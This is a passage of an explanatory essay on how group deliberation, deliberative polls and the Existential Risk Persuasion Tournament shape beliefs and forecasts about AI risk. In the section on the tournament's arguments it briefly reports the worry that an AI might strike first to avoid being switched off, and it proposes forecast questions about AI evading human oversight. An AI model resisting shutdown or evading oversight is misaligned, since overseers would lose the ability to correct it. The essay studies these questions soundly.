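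The first estimates should also stay anonymous. Lorenz and colleagues noticed that first answers seemed less varied when students knew others would see them. They suggest that students may have avoided answers that might look odd.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, extends these precautions to the whole exchange. Participants give their estimates anonymously, receive a summary from a coordinator, often with reasons, and revise their estimates over several rounds. This keeps anyone from dominating by talking the most and lets people change their estimates without backing down in public.

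The evidence that exchanging estimates makes them more accurate is mixed. Becker and colleagues treat the online exchange of numbers as a version of Delphi. The group's average improved in 61% of trials in three earlier experiments of this kind, but in only 45% of trials in their own experiment. The method's main advantage may be that it is safer than open discussion when most people's estimates are on the wrong side of the average. In those cases, it did better than discussion in both the earlier and the new data, though the difference in the new experiment was well within what chance could produce.

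Exchanging only numbers also leaves out the arguments, which seem to have helped the groups of five. A group discussing AI could get some of the benefits of both numbers and arguments if its members wrote down private estimates, shared their reasons and sources, talked, and then privately wrote down new estimates. It could also split into several small groups and compare their answers.

None of this helps much if everyone has read the same book beforehand. Their private estimates will share the book's mistakes, and averaging can't remove a mistake they all make. In the simulations in *You All Need to Hear This* (2026), the gain from deliberation depends on how people acquire their evidence and how varied it is at the start. Ruth's group might therefore do better if half its members spent a month reading the sceptics and the other half spent it reading the people who are worried, before anyone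 gave a number.

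## Does balanced, organised deliberation avoid group pressure?

Few groups of friends will write down private estimates and divide the reading before they talk, but a deliberative poll builds similar precautions into an organised event. A sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced materials, talks in small moderated groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method and directs the Stanford lab that has run many of these polls.

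### How a deliberative poll works

The organisers first survey people chosen as randomly as possible, then invite them to the event. This should avoid an audience like the one at the Harvard lecture, where people came because the subject already interested them. The organisers usually pay participants for their time, which helps attract people who don't care about the topic.

Before participants meet, the organisers give them arguments for and against each proposal, so that no single speaker chooses what they hear. The organisers then assign participants to small groups at random, which makes it unlikely that everyone in a group starts on the same side.

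*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford's online platform, where software moderates video calls of 5 to 12 people. Anyone who wants to speak joins a visible queue and gets up to 45 seconds. The software also nudges people who have stayed silent and steps in if someone is rude, so it's harder for a few confident people to take over. Each group then writes questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, so members don't have to rely on whoever in the group sounds best informed.

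Groups can vote to move on to the next topic, but they don't vote on the proposals or try to reach a consensus. A show of hands would show everyone the majority view and give the rest a reason to conform. At the end, each person fills in the questionnaire again in private, so someone who went along with the group during the discussion can still give her real opinion. Many polls also have a control group that answers both surveys without taking part, so researchers can allow for changes that come from the news or from answering the same questions twice.

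In practice, the sampling is far from perfect. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a poll about AI chatbots that Meta and the Stanford lab held in October 2023. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, all from panels that people choose to join. Of these, 5,476 were interested in taking part, the organisers invited 3,974, and 1,545 took part. The researchers can weight the results to match each country's mix of ages and education, but they can't adjust for people's willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

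The control groups were imperfect too. The organisers invited people at random, but only 39% of those invited took part, while 74% of the control group answered the second survey. In Germany, participants and controls differed significantly on about a third of the proposals before the deliberation began.

### When everyone starts on the same side

Deliberation can polarise people when groups are not mixed. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006) had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative. People within each group agreed more than before, and the views of participants from the two cities moved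 further apart.

When people who lean the same way talk to each other, they then lean further that way, which psychologists call group polarisation. Private questionnaires don't prevent it. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike after discussion.

Part of the explanation is that as a group begins to lean one way, its members grow reluctant to mention facts that point the other way (Sunstein, 2000). But a group can polarise even if nobody holds anything back. Suppose six people who worry about AI each know two arguments for danger that the others haven't heard, and all six know the same reassuring argument. Once they have shared everything, each has heard ten new arguments, all of them for danger.

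If those ten arguments are good and independent, the six people are right to become more worried, but they should also allow for the arguments they would have heard in a different group. The liberals and conservatives in Colorado don't seem to have done much of this, since discussion moved the two groups in opposite directions on the same three issues.

The Colorado experiment was small, and other research has had mixed results. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation, about half of which reported that polarisation increased and half that it decreased. Sunstein himself accepted that the groups in Fishkin's polls don't systematically polarise, and attributed this to the polls' setting and materials.

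### What happened in 21 polls

Researchers who run deliberative polls have since tested this on a much larger scale. They pooled 21 polls, mostly from the United States and Britain, in which 5,736 people discussed 139 issues in 372 small groups. They counted each group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, for a total of 2,601. They scored every opinion from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and looked for three faults.

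Homogenisation means that a group's opinions become more alike. The researchers measured it as the fall in the opinions' standard deviation, a measure of spread. Polarisation is how far the group's average opinion moves toward the nearer end of the scale. A move from 0.6 to 0.7 is a polarisation of 0.1, and a move from 0.6 to 0.5 is a polarisation of −0.1. Domination is how far the average moves toward the initial views of the group's more advantaged members (men, the better educated, the better paid, or people who are all three).

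| | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

If people had mainly been seeking approval or deferring to one another, all three shares should have been well above 50%. Only homogenisation was above 50%, and only slightly. Groups moved toward the middle a little more often than toward the extremes. The average person moved by 0.2, almost one step on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so the effects weren't small simply because people kept their original views.

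This is good evidence that mixed groups with balanced materials avoid what happened in Colorado. It also fits Siu's conclusion that people with more skill and status don't have more influence when organisers structure the discussion well. The researchers had an interest in the method's success, but it's hard to see how that could have produced such small effects across 2,601 cases.

However, these measures could miss faults such as slanted briefing materials, which might push every group the same way on an issue. That shift would count as polarisation if the groups already leaned that way and as moderation if they leaned the other way, so the shifts could cancel out over 139 issues. The test also counts movement toward an extreme as a warning sign, although the evidence sometimes supports an extreme view.

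### Who changes places with whom

Goyal and colleagues looked at a different sign that people have reconsidered, namely whether their ratings change order. Suppose Ruth rates a proposal 8 out of 10 and Paul rates it 2. If she moves to 6 and he moves to 4 after a discussion, they may only have drifted toward the middle. If she instead moves to 4 and he moves to 6, the gap between them is the same, but Paul now rates the proposal higher than Ruth does.

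They measured it with Kendall's τ (tau), which is the share of all pairs of participants who stay in the same order minus the share who swap. If no pairs swap, τ is 1, even if everyone has moved ten points in the same direction. If half the pairs swap, it is 0.

They applied this to the 2023 chatbot poll and to one that Meta held in 2022 on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, with 6,342 participants from 32 countries. These are the median results across all the questions:

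| | τ, participants | τ, controls | Pairs that swapped, participants | Pairs that swapped, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 38% | 35% |
| 2023 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 34% | 31% |

Participants swapped places more than controls on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023, so the effect is very consistent. It is also small, because deliberation added only about three pairs in a hundred to the roughly one third that swapped without it. Those pairs presumably swapped because many people don't have a settled opinion and answer somewhat differently the second time.

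Those extra swaps could even come from conformity. Suppose Anna starts at 4 and joins a group whose other members average 8, while Ben starts at 6 and joins one whose other members average 2. If both move halfway toward the others' average without hearing any arguments, Anna ends at 6 and Ben at 4, so they have swapped places. Participants could join up to four sessions, probably with different people each time, which would weaken this effect but not remove it.

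Goyal and colleagues also found that deliberation doesn't always make opinions more alike. Among participants in 2022, opinions became more spread out on 39% of questions, which would be unlikely if the group only wanted to agree. In the control groups, by contrast, opinions became slightly less spread out on nearly every question. This suggests that some of the slight convergence in the 21 earlier polls might have happened without any discussion.

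### Did people follow reasons or the room?

To find out why people changed their views, Goyal and colleagues analysed discussions from *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 poll of 617 people involving 38 American colleges and universities. Its topics included electing the president by popular vote and a wealth tax. They used a language model to rate 6,232 statements on whether each one supported the proposal, whether it offered something new, and whether it used examples or anecdotes to support its point.

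People moved toward the view they heard in their room. In rooms where statements were one point more favourable on a scale from 0 to 2, average opinion rose by about 1.6 points more on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who had said nothing on the topic, the difference was about 1.2 points. When the statements were also one point better justified, on a scale from 1 to 5, the overall difference grew from about 1.6 to about 2.1 points. New ideas had no detectable effect.

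The organisers had assigned people to rooms at random, so participants had little reason to think the people in their own room were wiser than those in any other. Yet their opinions shifted with the views expressed in their room. Some of this must be legitimate, because different rooms hear different arguments, and the extra effect of justified statements suggests that reasons mattered. But even in a room with an average level of justification, the link between what people heard and how their opinions changed was strong.

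"Justified" also meant only that a speaker had given an example or anecdote. A vivid story about one unlucky worker would have counted, though it may be poor evidence of whether a policy works. So people may have responded to good reasons, or to weak evidence that was memorable.

This poll had no control group, and the direction of causation is uncertain. The briefing materials could have changed a participant's mind before she spoke, and so led her to make supportive comments. Looking only at participants who stayed silent reduces this problem, but they had read the same materials, which could have changed their minds too.

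### What people learn, and how long it lasts

Participants in the chatbot poll answered five factual questions before and after the event. The share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose from 34% to 50% in the United States and from 40% to 60% in Germany. Americans, Germans and Spaniards improved on all five questions. Brazilians improved on four, but became slightly worse at picking the right description of how chatbots work.

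All the answers were in the briefing materials, so these gains show that people took in what the organisers gave them. People who had only been following the group would have had little reason to learn what a hallucination is. But half of the Americans still got that question wrong at the end.

New facts can change opinions a great deal. In *America in One Room*, more than 500 registered voters from around the United States met to discuss national issues. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Fishkin's explanation, in his own book, is that many of the Republicans had thought these immigrants paid no taxes and might be a source of crime, then learned in the discussions that they pay considerable taxes and have low crime rates. But we can't tell from the fall alone how much was due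 to these facts and how much to meeting people who disagreed. Lindell notes that people with less knowledge tend to change their opinions more, as they did at Harvard.

Researchers surveyed the participants and a control group again about a year after the weekend. The two groups still differed in how they planned to vote and in how they voted. But this doesn't show that participants kept their new opinions on immigration, because the weekend may have changed their votes by making them more interested in politics.

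### Deliberation made people more positive about AI

In all four countries, more participants in the 2023 chatbot poll thought AI had a positive impact after the event than before it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

Participants in other deliberative polls also became more positive about AI. Meta held a third forum in October 2024, with about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports large increases in several of these countries in how beneficial people thought AI was. In a separate poll, summarised in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, participants were asked whether governments should use AI to help resettle refugees, run a welfare-to-work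 programme and decide on parole. They became more supportive after learning about each case, and the poll had a control group. In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, Arnesen, Tai and Serban take it as established that deliberative polls can make people more optimistic about AI, and ask who changes most.

At Harvard, by contrast, people became more worried after a talk on why AI could kill everyone. The two results don't strictly conflict, because someone can come to see chatbots as more useful and also think a future system is more likely to cause a catastrophe. But the talk and the polls both do poorly on the first test of sound belief change, because an observer who knew the programme could have guessed which way opinion would move.

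### How much do the materials decide?

Meta, which develops AI chatbots, chose the four countries in the 2023 poll. But an advisory committee checked the briefing materials, and participants heard about chatbots' faults as well as their benefits. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points. That rise would be hard to explain if the materials had simply advertised chatbots.

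Participants also became warier of some practices. Chang and colleagues compared how participants' and controls' opinions changed on 36 proposals in each of the four countries. The changes differed significantly in 30 of the 144 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about seven. The largest difference was in Brazil, where support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.1 points more on a ten-point scale among participants than among controls.

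The rise in optimism is less certain, because Chang and colleagues report only the before-and-after change, without subtracting any change in the control group. The share of participants who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the surveys, so some may have become more positive because they tried a chatbot and liked it.

The choice of topic may affect people's beliefs more than any slant in the materials. A weekend discussion of how chatbots should treat their users presupposes that companies will keep building them, and draws attention to everyday uses. The same people might come away gloomier from a weekend discussing whether anyone could stop a much more capable system, even if both sets of materials were fair.

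It's also hard to say what fair materials on AI catastrophe would look like. Suppose there are twelve independent considerations, each of which should double or halve the odds a person gives to catastrophe. Someone who starts at 5% should fall to about 0.3% if four considerations favour catastrophe and eight count against it, and rise to about 46% if those numbers are reversed. A briefing that presented four on each side would leave them at 5% in both cases. So although giving each side equal space protects people from a one-sided speaker, it can mislead them when the evidence favours one side.

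Organisers could measure the effect of the materials by asking worried experts to write one balanced briefing and sceptical experts to write another, then randomly assigning half of the groups to each. If the two halves ended up with very different views, the choice of authors would matter more than the discussion.

### Opinions that nobody can score

More recent polls have covered AI agents and AI legislation. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed how companies should develop and deploy AI agents, according to Stanford FSI. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI act, with control groups of 273 and 67. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the act dealt with algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as work,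 housing and healthcare. The act never came into force. Governing's *Colorado Revamps Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes how lawmakers replaced it after years of argument.

None of these polls was about AI catastrophe. Their questions were mostly about what companies and governments should do, and nobody can mark such answers right or wrong. If a participant decides that landlords should have to tell applicants when an algorithm has rejected them, no later event will show that she was mistaken. The 21-poll study says the ideal would be to compare each opinion with the one the person would hold with unlimited information and time to think, but it acknowledges that nobody can know what that opinion is.

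A deliberative poll on AI catastrophe could do somewhat better if it included the fourth test, forecasts on related questions that resolve soon. Organisers could ask participants and controls how likely it is that, within a year, an AI system will pass a particular test of dangerous abilities, or that a company will report an AI system evading human oversight. They would already have a mixed sample, private questionnaires and a control group, so they would only need to add a page of questions and check the forecasts a year later.

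## What happened when superforecasters and experts argued about AI extinction?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked people how likely an AI catastrophe is, which none of the deliberative polls on AI did. It ran from June to October with 169 participants, and paid people both to be accurate and to persuade one another. The participants wrote each other millions of words, but at the end the AI experts still thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

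### Four stages

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's account of the AI forecasts, written with the institute, swaps these numbers, but its table of answers lists 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and nine in climate, and 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general.

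Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes the stages in *#200*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). Everyone first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. The organisers then put people in teams, with superforecasters separate from experts and the experts' fields mixed together, and asked them to revise their forecasts. Next they merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and revised once more. People gave reasons for their forecasts at every stage.

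All participants had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe. Each also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as AI progress, and could choose to answer more.

Starting with private estimates was a sensible precaution. The second stage seems less wise because it grouped similar people together, as the Colorado experiment did. The superforecasters had already discussed the questions at length with one another before they met the experts.

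### Paying for answers nobody can check

The organisers could score forecasts for years up to 2030 against what happened. For later years they used reciprocal scoring, a method that Karger and colleagues had recommended for such questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, scoring higher the closer these predictions were. Hadshar cites some evidence that people who do well at this also forecast short-run events well, but nobody knows whether they are better at forecasting events decades away.

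Suppose a participant named Ruth thought extinction had a 30% chance but expected the superforecasters to say 1%. Her best prediction of the superforecasters' answer would be 1%, and she would lose nothing by giving 30% as her own forecast. If the organisers had scored her own forecast by its closeness to the median, she would have had a financial incentive to report a number she didn't believe.

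That difference was easy to miss. One superforecaster who took part thought the rule rewarded forecasts that matched the median of other participants and so encouraged groupthink, though the incentive may have been too weak to do much harm. Even someone who understood the rule as Hadshar describes it could earn more by studying the other participants than by studying AI.

The people who predicted others best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five AI experts, both well below the medians for their full groups. This is weak support for the low estimates. Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. People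 with typical views also have an advantage in predicting what others think.

To reward persuasion, the organisers paid cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. This should have encouraged people to explain themselves clearly, but a team of sceptics may well find arguments for scepticism the most useful. The prizes therefore rewarded good arguments only to the extent that teammates could recognise them.

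### The estimates

For the tournament, an AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. A world in which people survived but permanently lost control to AI would have counted as neither. These were the medians among 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
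|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

To go from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would need evidence that is about eight times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. Ruth's move from 5% to 30% requires equally strong evidence. If the experts had such evidence and could explain it, four months should have been enough time.

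Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger concludes that experts don't exaggerate all small probabilities. However, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, so their AI estimates probably reflect, in part, a general sense of how fragile the world is.

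The two groups agreed more about what to do. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their estimate for an AI catastrophe. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI.

### What they disagreed about

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of abilities, and the median date for its arrival was 2046 among the experts and 2060 among the superforecasters. The experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. They differed much more about the consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2 to 3%.

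Hadshar summarises the arguments the teams wrote up. Participants who thought extinction unlikely said that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down the millions of people living in remote places. They expected people to defend themselves and to refuse to put AI in charge of critical systems because of the risk. Worried participants replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, and that it might strike first to avoid being switched off. They thought people would give it control of critical systems because it would run them much more efficiently.

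Few of these points can be demonstrated to a group, even by someone who is right. The argument about remote places is perhaps the most concrete, and it counts against extinction much more than against catastrophe. This may be one reason the groups were somewhat closer on catastrophe, where the experts' median was 5.6 times the superforecasters', than on extinction, where it was 7.9 times.

A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, this assumption raised the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Hadshar takes this to mean that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate if they assume AGI.

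That reading is doubtful, because the survey asked about human extinction without naming a cause. In the tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, though the mix of people was different. Being asked to assume AGI may therefore have changed their estimates very little. The medians still differed sixfold when both groups imagined the same technology, so they can't have been disagreeing only about when it will arrive.

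### Slightly closer, but more sceptical

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The AI experts and superforecasters ended slightly closer together on AI risk than they began. The superforecasters, who were already more sceptical, lowered their estimates over those months, but the experts lowered theirs by more.

In an invented example, the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction falls from 5% to 3% and the superforecasters' falls from 1% to 0.4%. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate goes from five times the superforecasters' to 7.5 times. Karger notes that the ratio matters more to someone who decides how much to spend on preventing a disaster by multiplying its probability by its cost.

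A median can also change because people drop out. *Deep Analysis*, an unverified comparison by the AI model Claude of two versions of the tournament paper, quotes the published version as saying that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages. Those numbers fit the dropout rates that a reader took from the earlier version, 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If the experts who left had higher estimates than those who stayed, the experts' median would have fallen even if no one was persuaded.

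Social pressure is another possibility. Superforecasters greatly outnumbered AI experts on the extinction question, and one superforecaster suspected that this put mild pressure on the experts' position. A biology expert recalled going along with everyone else's AI predictions because they had little to add. Deferring was sensible for one person, but it made the majority look larger without adding any evidence.

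The superforecasters' growing scepticism could be due to group polarisation, since most of them leaned the same way and they spent the second stage together. Or they may have examined the case for danger and found it weaker than they had expected. The tournament can't separate these explanations, because all the superforecasters went through the same stages in the same order. If the organisers had put a random half of them straight into mixed teams, they could have measured how much talking among themselves first affected the superforecasters' forecasts.

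### A few people who did change their minds

Some individual changes of mind look sound. One expert recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates of AI risk, partly by offering considerations they hadn't thought of and partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions. Another exchange involved a sceptic who thought it a great mystery how a machine could understand cause and effect. A worried superforecaster pointed him to work he could check for himself, by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes. The sceptic came to think the problem might be solvable, though this settled only one of his doubts.

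The same superforecaster made a far larger change on another question, raising the chance of extinction from causes outside human control from 0.01% to 2%. Someone had pointed out that an alien invasion would count, and the organisers confirmed it. Carlsmith's limit implies that a person at 0.01% should expect at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 2%. Part of the change came from learning what the question covered, but the change also shows how far one neglected possibility can move a very small estimate. The superforecasters' median of about 0.004% suggests that few others made a similar change.

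### Why didn't they persuade each other?

Participants have blamed the format. They had been forecasting for months by the time the mixed teams formed, and the organisers no longer required them to post in the forum. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast about pandemics. Replies often took more than a week, and by then the participant had forgotten nearly everything that wasn't in their notes.

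Participants also had too many subjects to discuss. One superforecaster counted 59 questions and would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant had wanted to set up calls, and had often changed their mind in conversation but perhaps never in a written comment thread.

Others blamed the teams themselves. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another felt no connection to teammates who were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", and suggested teams of three to five. The organisers, by contrast, came to think they should perhaps have made people more anonymous. *Deep Analysis* quotes them as saying that people change their minds more easily in private, when they have not publicly committed to a position. Both suggestions could be right, because a tournament could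 combine conversation with private answers, as deliberative polls do.

Each side also thought the other poorly informed. The superforecaster who recommended Pearl found that many sceptics saw recent AI progress as the latest round of hype, and didn't notice anyone among the experts who knew much about machine learning. A sceptical participant thought that most of the worried people understood machine learning only superficially and had not engaged with the best criticisms of their view. These impressions come from people who cared enough to write about the tournament afterwards, and each saw only part of it. But if many participants didn't regard the other side as peers, they had a reason to ignore its forecasts.

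A less flattering explanation from Karger and colleagues is that people may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on questions about the distant future, because they wouldn't soon be embarrassed by the results. As evidence, they report that the people most convinced of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts.

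The overestimates suggest that these people misjudged how widely others shared their worry. The pattern of extreme forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who expects AI's effects to grow exponentially will also make ordinary forecasts for next year and extraordinary ones for 2100. Karger said in the interview that the beginning of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line.

The format can't be the whole explanation either, because the institute later held a longer exchange on AI alone, and participants' views still converged very little.

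### Whose opinions were these?

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. If the experts formed their views from the same books and friends, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. But attending a meetup doesn't show that they are wrong, and some may have joined the movement because they had already concluded that the risk was high.

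Karger thinks both groups may have been unrepresentative. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend some 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong. So the experts who took part may have been less worried than other experts, and the superforecasters more worried than other superforecasters. In that case, the true gap between the two groups is larger than the measured gap.

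The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes reviews of research, took up several of these issues, beginning with *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, its reviewers asked whether the organisers had chosen the experts reasonably, whether dropouts had biased the results, and whether participants had anchored on earlier forecasts that the organisers showed them. They also criticised the lack of training for participants. For AI extinction, the background material listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%. An expert with no firm number in mind could easily have started at 5% and adjusted down to 3%.

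Another criticism was that the confidence intervals didn't properly capture the uncertainty. They show how precisely the organisers measured each group's median opinion, but not how unsure each forecaster was or how far the whole group might be from the truth. Karger warns readers not to assume that the right answer lies between the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts.

### How good were the short-run forecasts?

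By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

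The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four questions. Three were about language models' scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

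| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The climate and AI experts were mostly different people, but both groups of experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, so the AI results alone would give too favourable an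 impression of experts in general.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Collecting the forecasts and taking their median could have achieved this gain without any discussion.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change, and extending the current trend. Even the median forecast did not beat the extended trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, which favored these methods. This should temper hopes that careful argument will improve forecasts, although a simple trend gives little guidance about an event that has never happened.

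### Which changes of mind would have helped?

On the four AI questions, superforecasters would have done better by moving toward the experts. If we treat the probabilities in the table as each group's forecasts, the superforecasters' average squared error is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Forecasts halfway between the two groups would have scored 0.69, better than the superforecasters but worse than the experts.

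Both groups would have gained more accuracy by giving higher probabilities than the experts did. Someone who gave each of these outcomes a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. A group that treated the experts' forecasts as the upper limit of what was reasonable would have ruled out the most accurate answers, however fairly it weighed everyone's opinion.

The tournament lacks the data to apply the fourth test of sound belief change, which is better forecasts on related questions that do resolve. Karger says that too few people gave early forecasts on the short-run questions to compare them with the final ones, which he considers a flaw in the project. The results therefore show how accurate people were after months of discussion, but not whether the discussion made them more accurate.

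During the tournament, the AI experts may have abandoned a more accurate view of where AI spending was heading. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run fell from $10 billion to $180 million, much closer to the sceptics' figure. Their final forecast for 2024 was about $65 million, and the superforecasters' was $35 million. That September, Karger said he expected both to be too low, and the superforecasters' to be further off. But the question was optional, and only two AI experts answered a similar one about computing power. With so few people, one expert leaving or correcting a mistake could have moved the median a long way.

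### Why this doesn't settle the risk by 2100

The AI results are a reason to trust the experts somewhat more, but they change the risk estimate only slightly. Someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 would have put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 1.7%, midway between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four outcomes largely reflect one fact, the rapid improvement of language models, so multiplying their ratios, which gives about 65, would overcount the evidence. If the results together count as one observation with a ratio of 3, this person's trust in the experts should rise from 50% to 75%, and their estimate of extinction from 1.7% to 2.3%. Complete trust in the experts would raise the estimate only to 3%.

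This calculation also assumes that people who forecast AI progress better also judge its dangers better. When the institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks, all the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others.

The lack of a correlation doesn't show that the worried and the unworried are equally likely to be right. Karger's team found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made similar short-run forecasts. Similar forecasts get similar scores, so the scores could hardly have shown which group was right about 2100.

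Superforecasters who gave low estimates of extinction risk because they doubted that AI could become powerful this century had good reason to raise them after AI won a gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad. The result should hardly have changed the minds of those who expected powerful AI but thought people would keep it away from critical systems.

More questions resolve in 2030, including some that divide the groups more sharply. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

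The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so their estimates don't reflect any of the progress that surprised them. The institute has since announced LEAP, a panel of experts who will forecast AI progress repeatedly over a longer period. Repeated forecasts can show whether people who underestimate AI one year revise their views the next, and Augenblick and Rabin's measure can show whether they change their minds too much. If the institute randomly assigned some members to discuss their forecasts and others to work alone, it could also measure whether arguing about AI makes people better at predicting it, which the tournament could not.

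## Why did a closer exchange between sceptics and the concerned not end the disagreement?

Karger and colleagues report that months of discussion in the 2022 tournament hardly moved either side on AI. Some readers suspected that the participants had too many subjects to discuss, or that the superforecasters had never heard the case for danger from people who could argue it well. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration on AI alone.

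Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median sceptic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

### Eight weeks of argument

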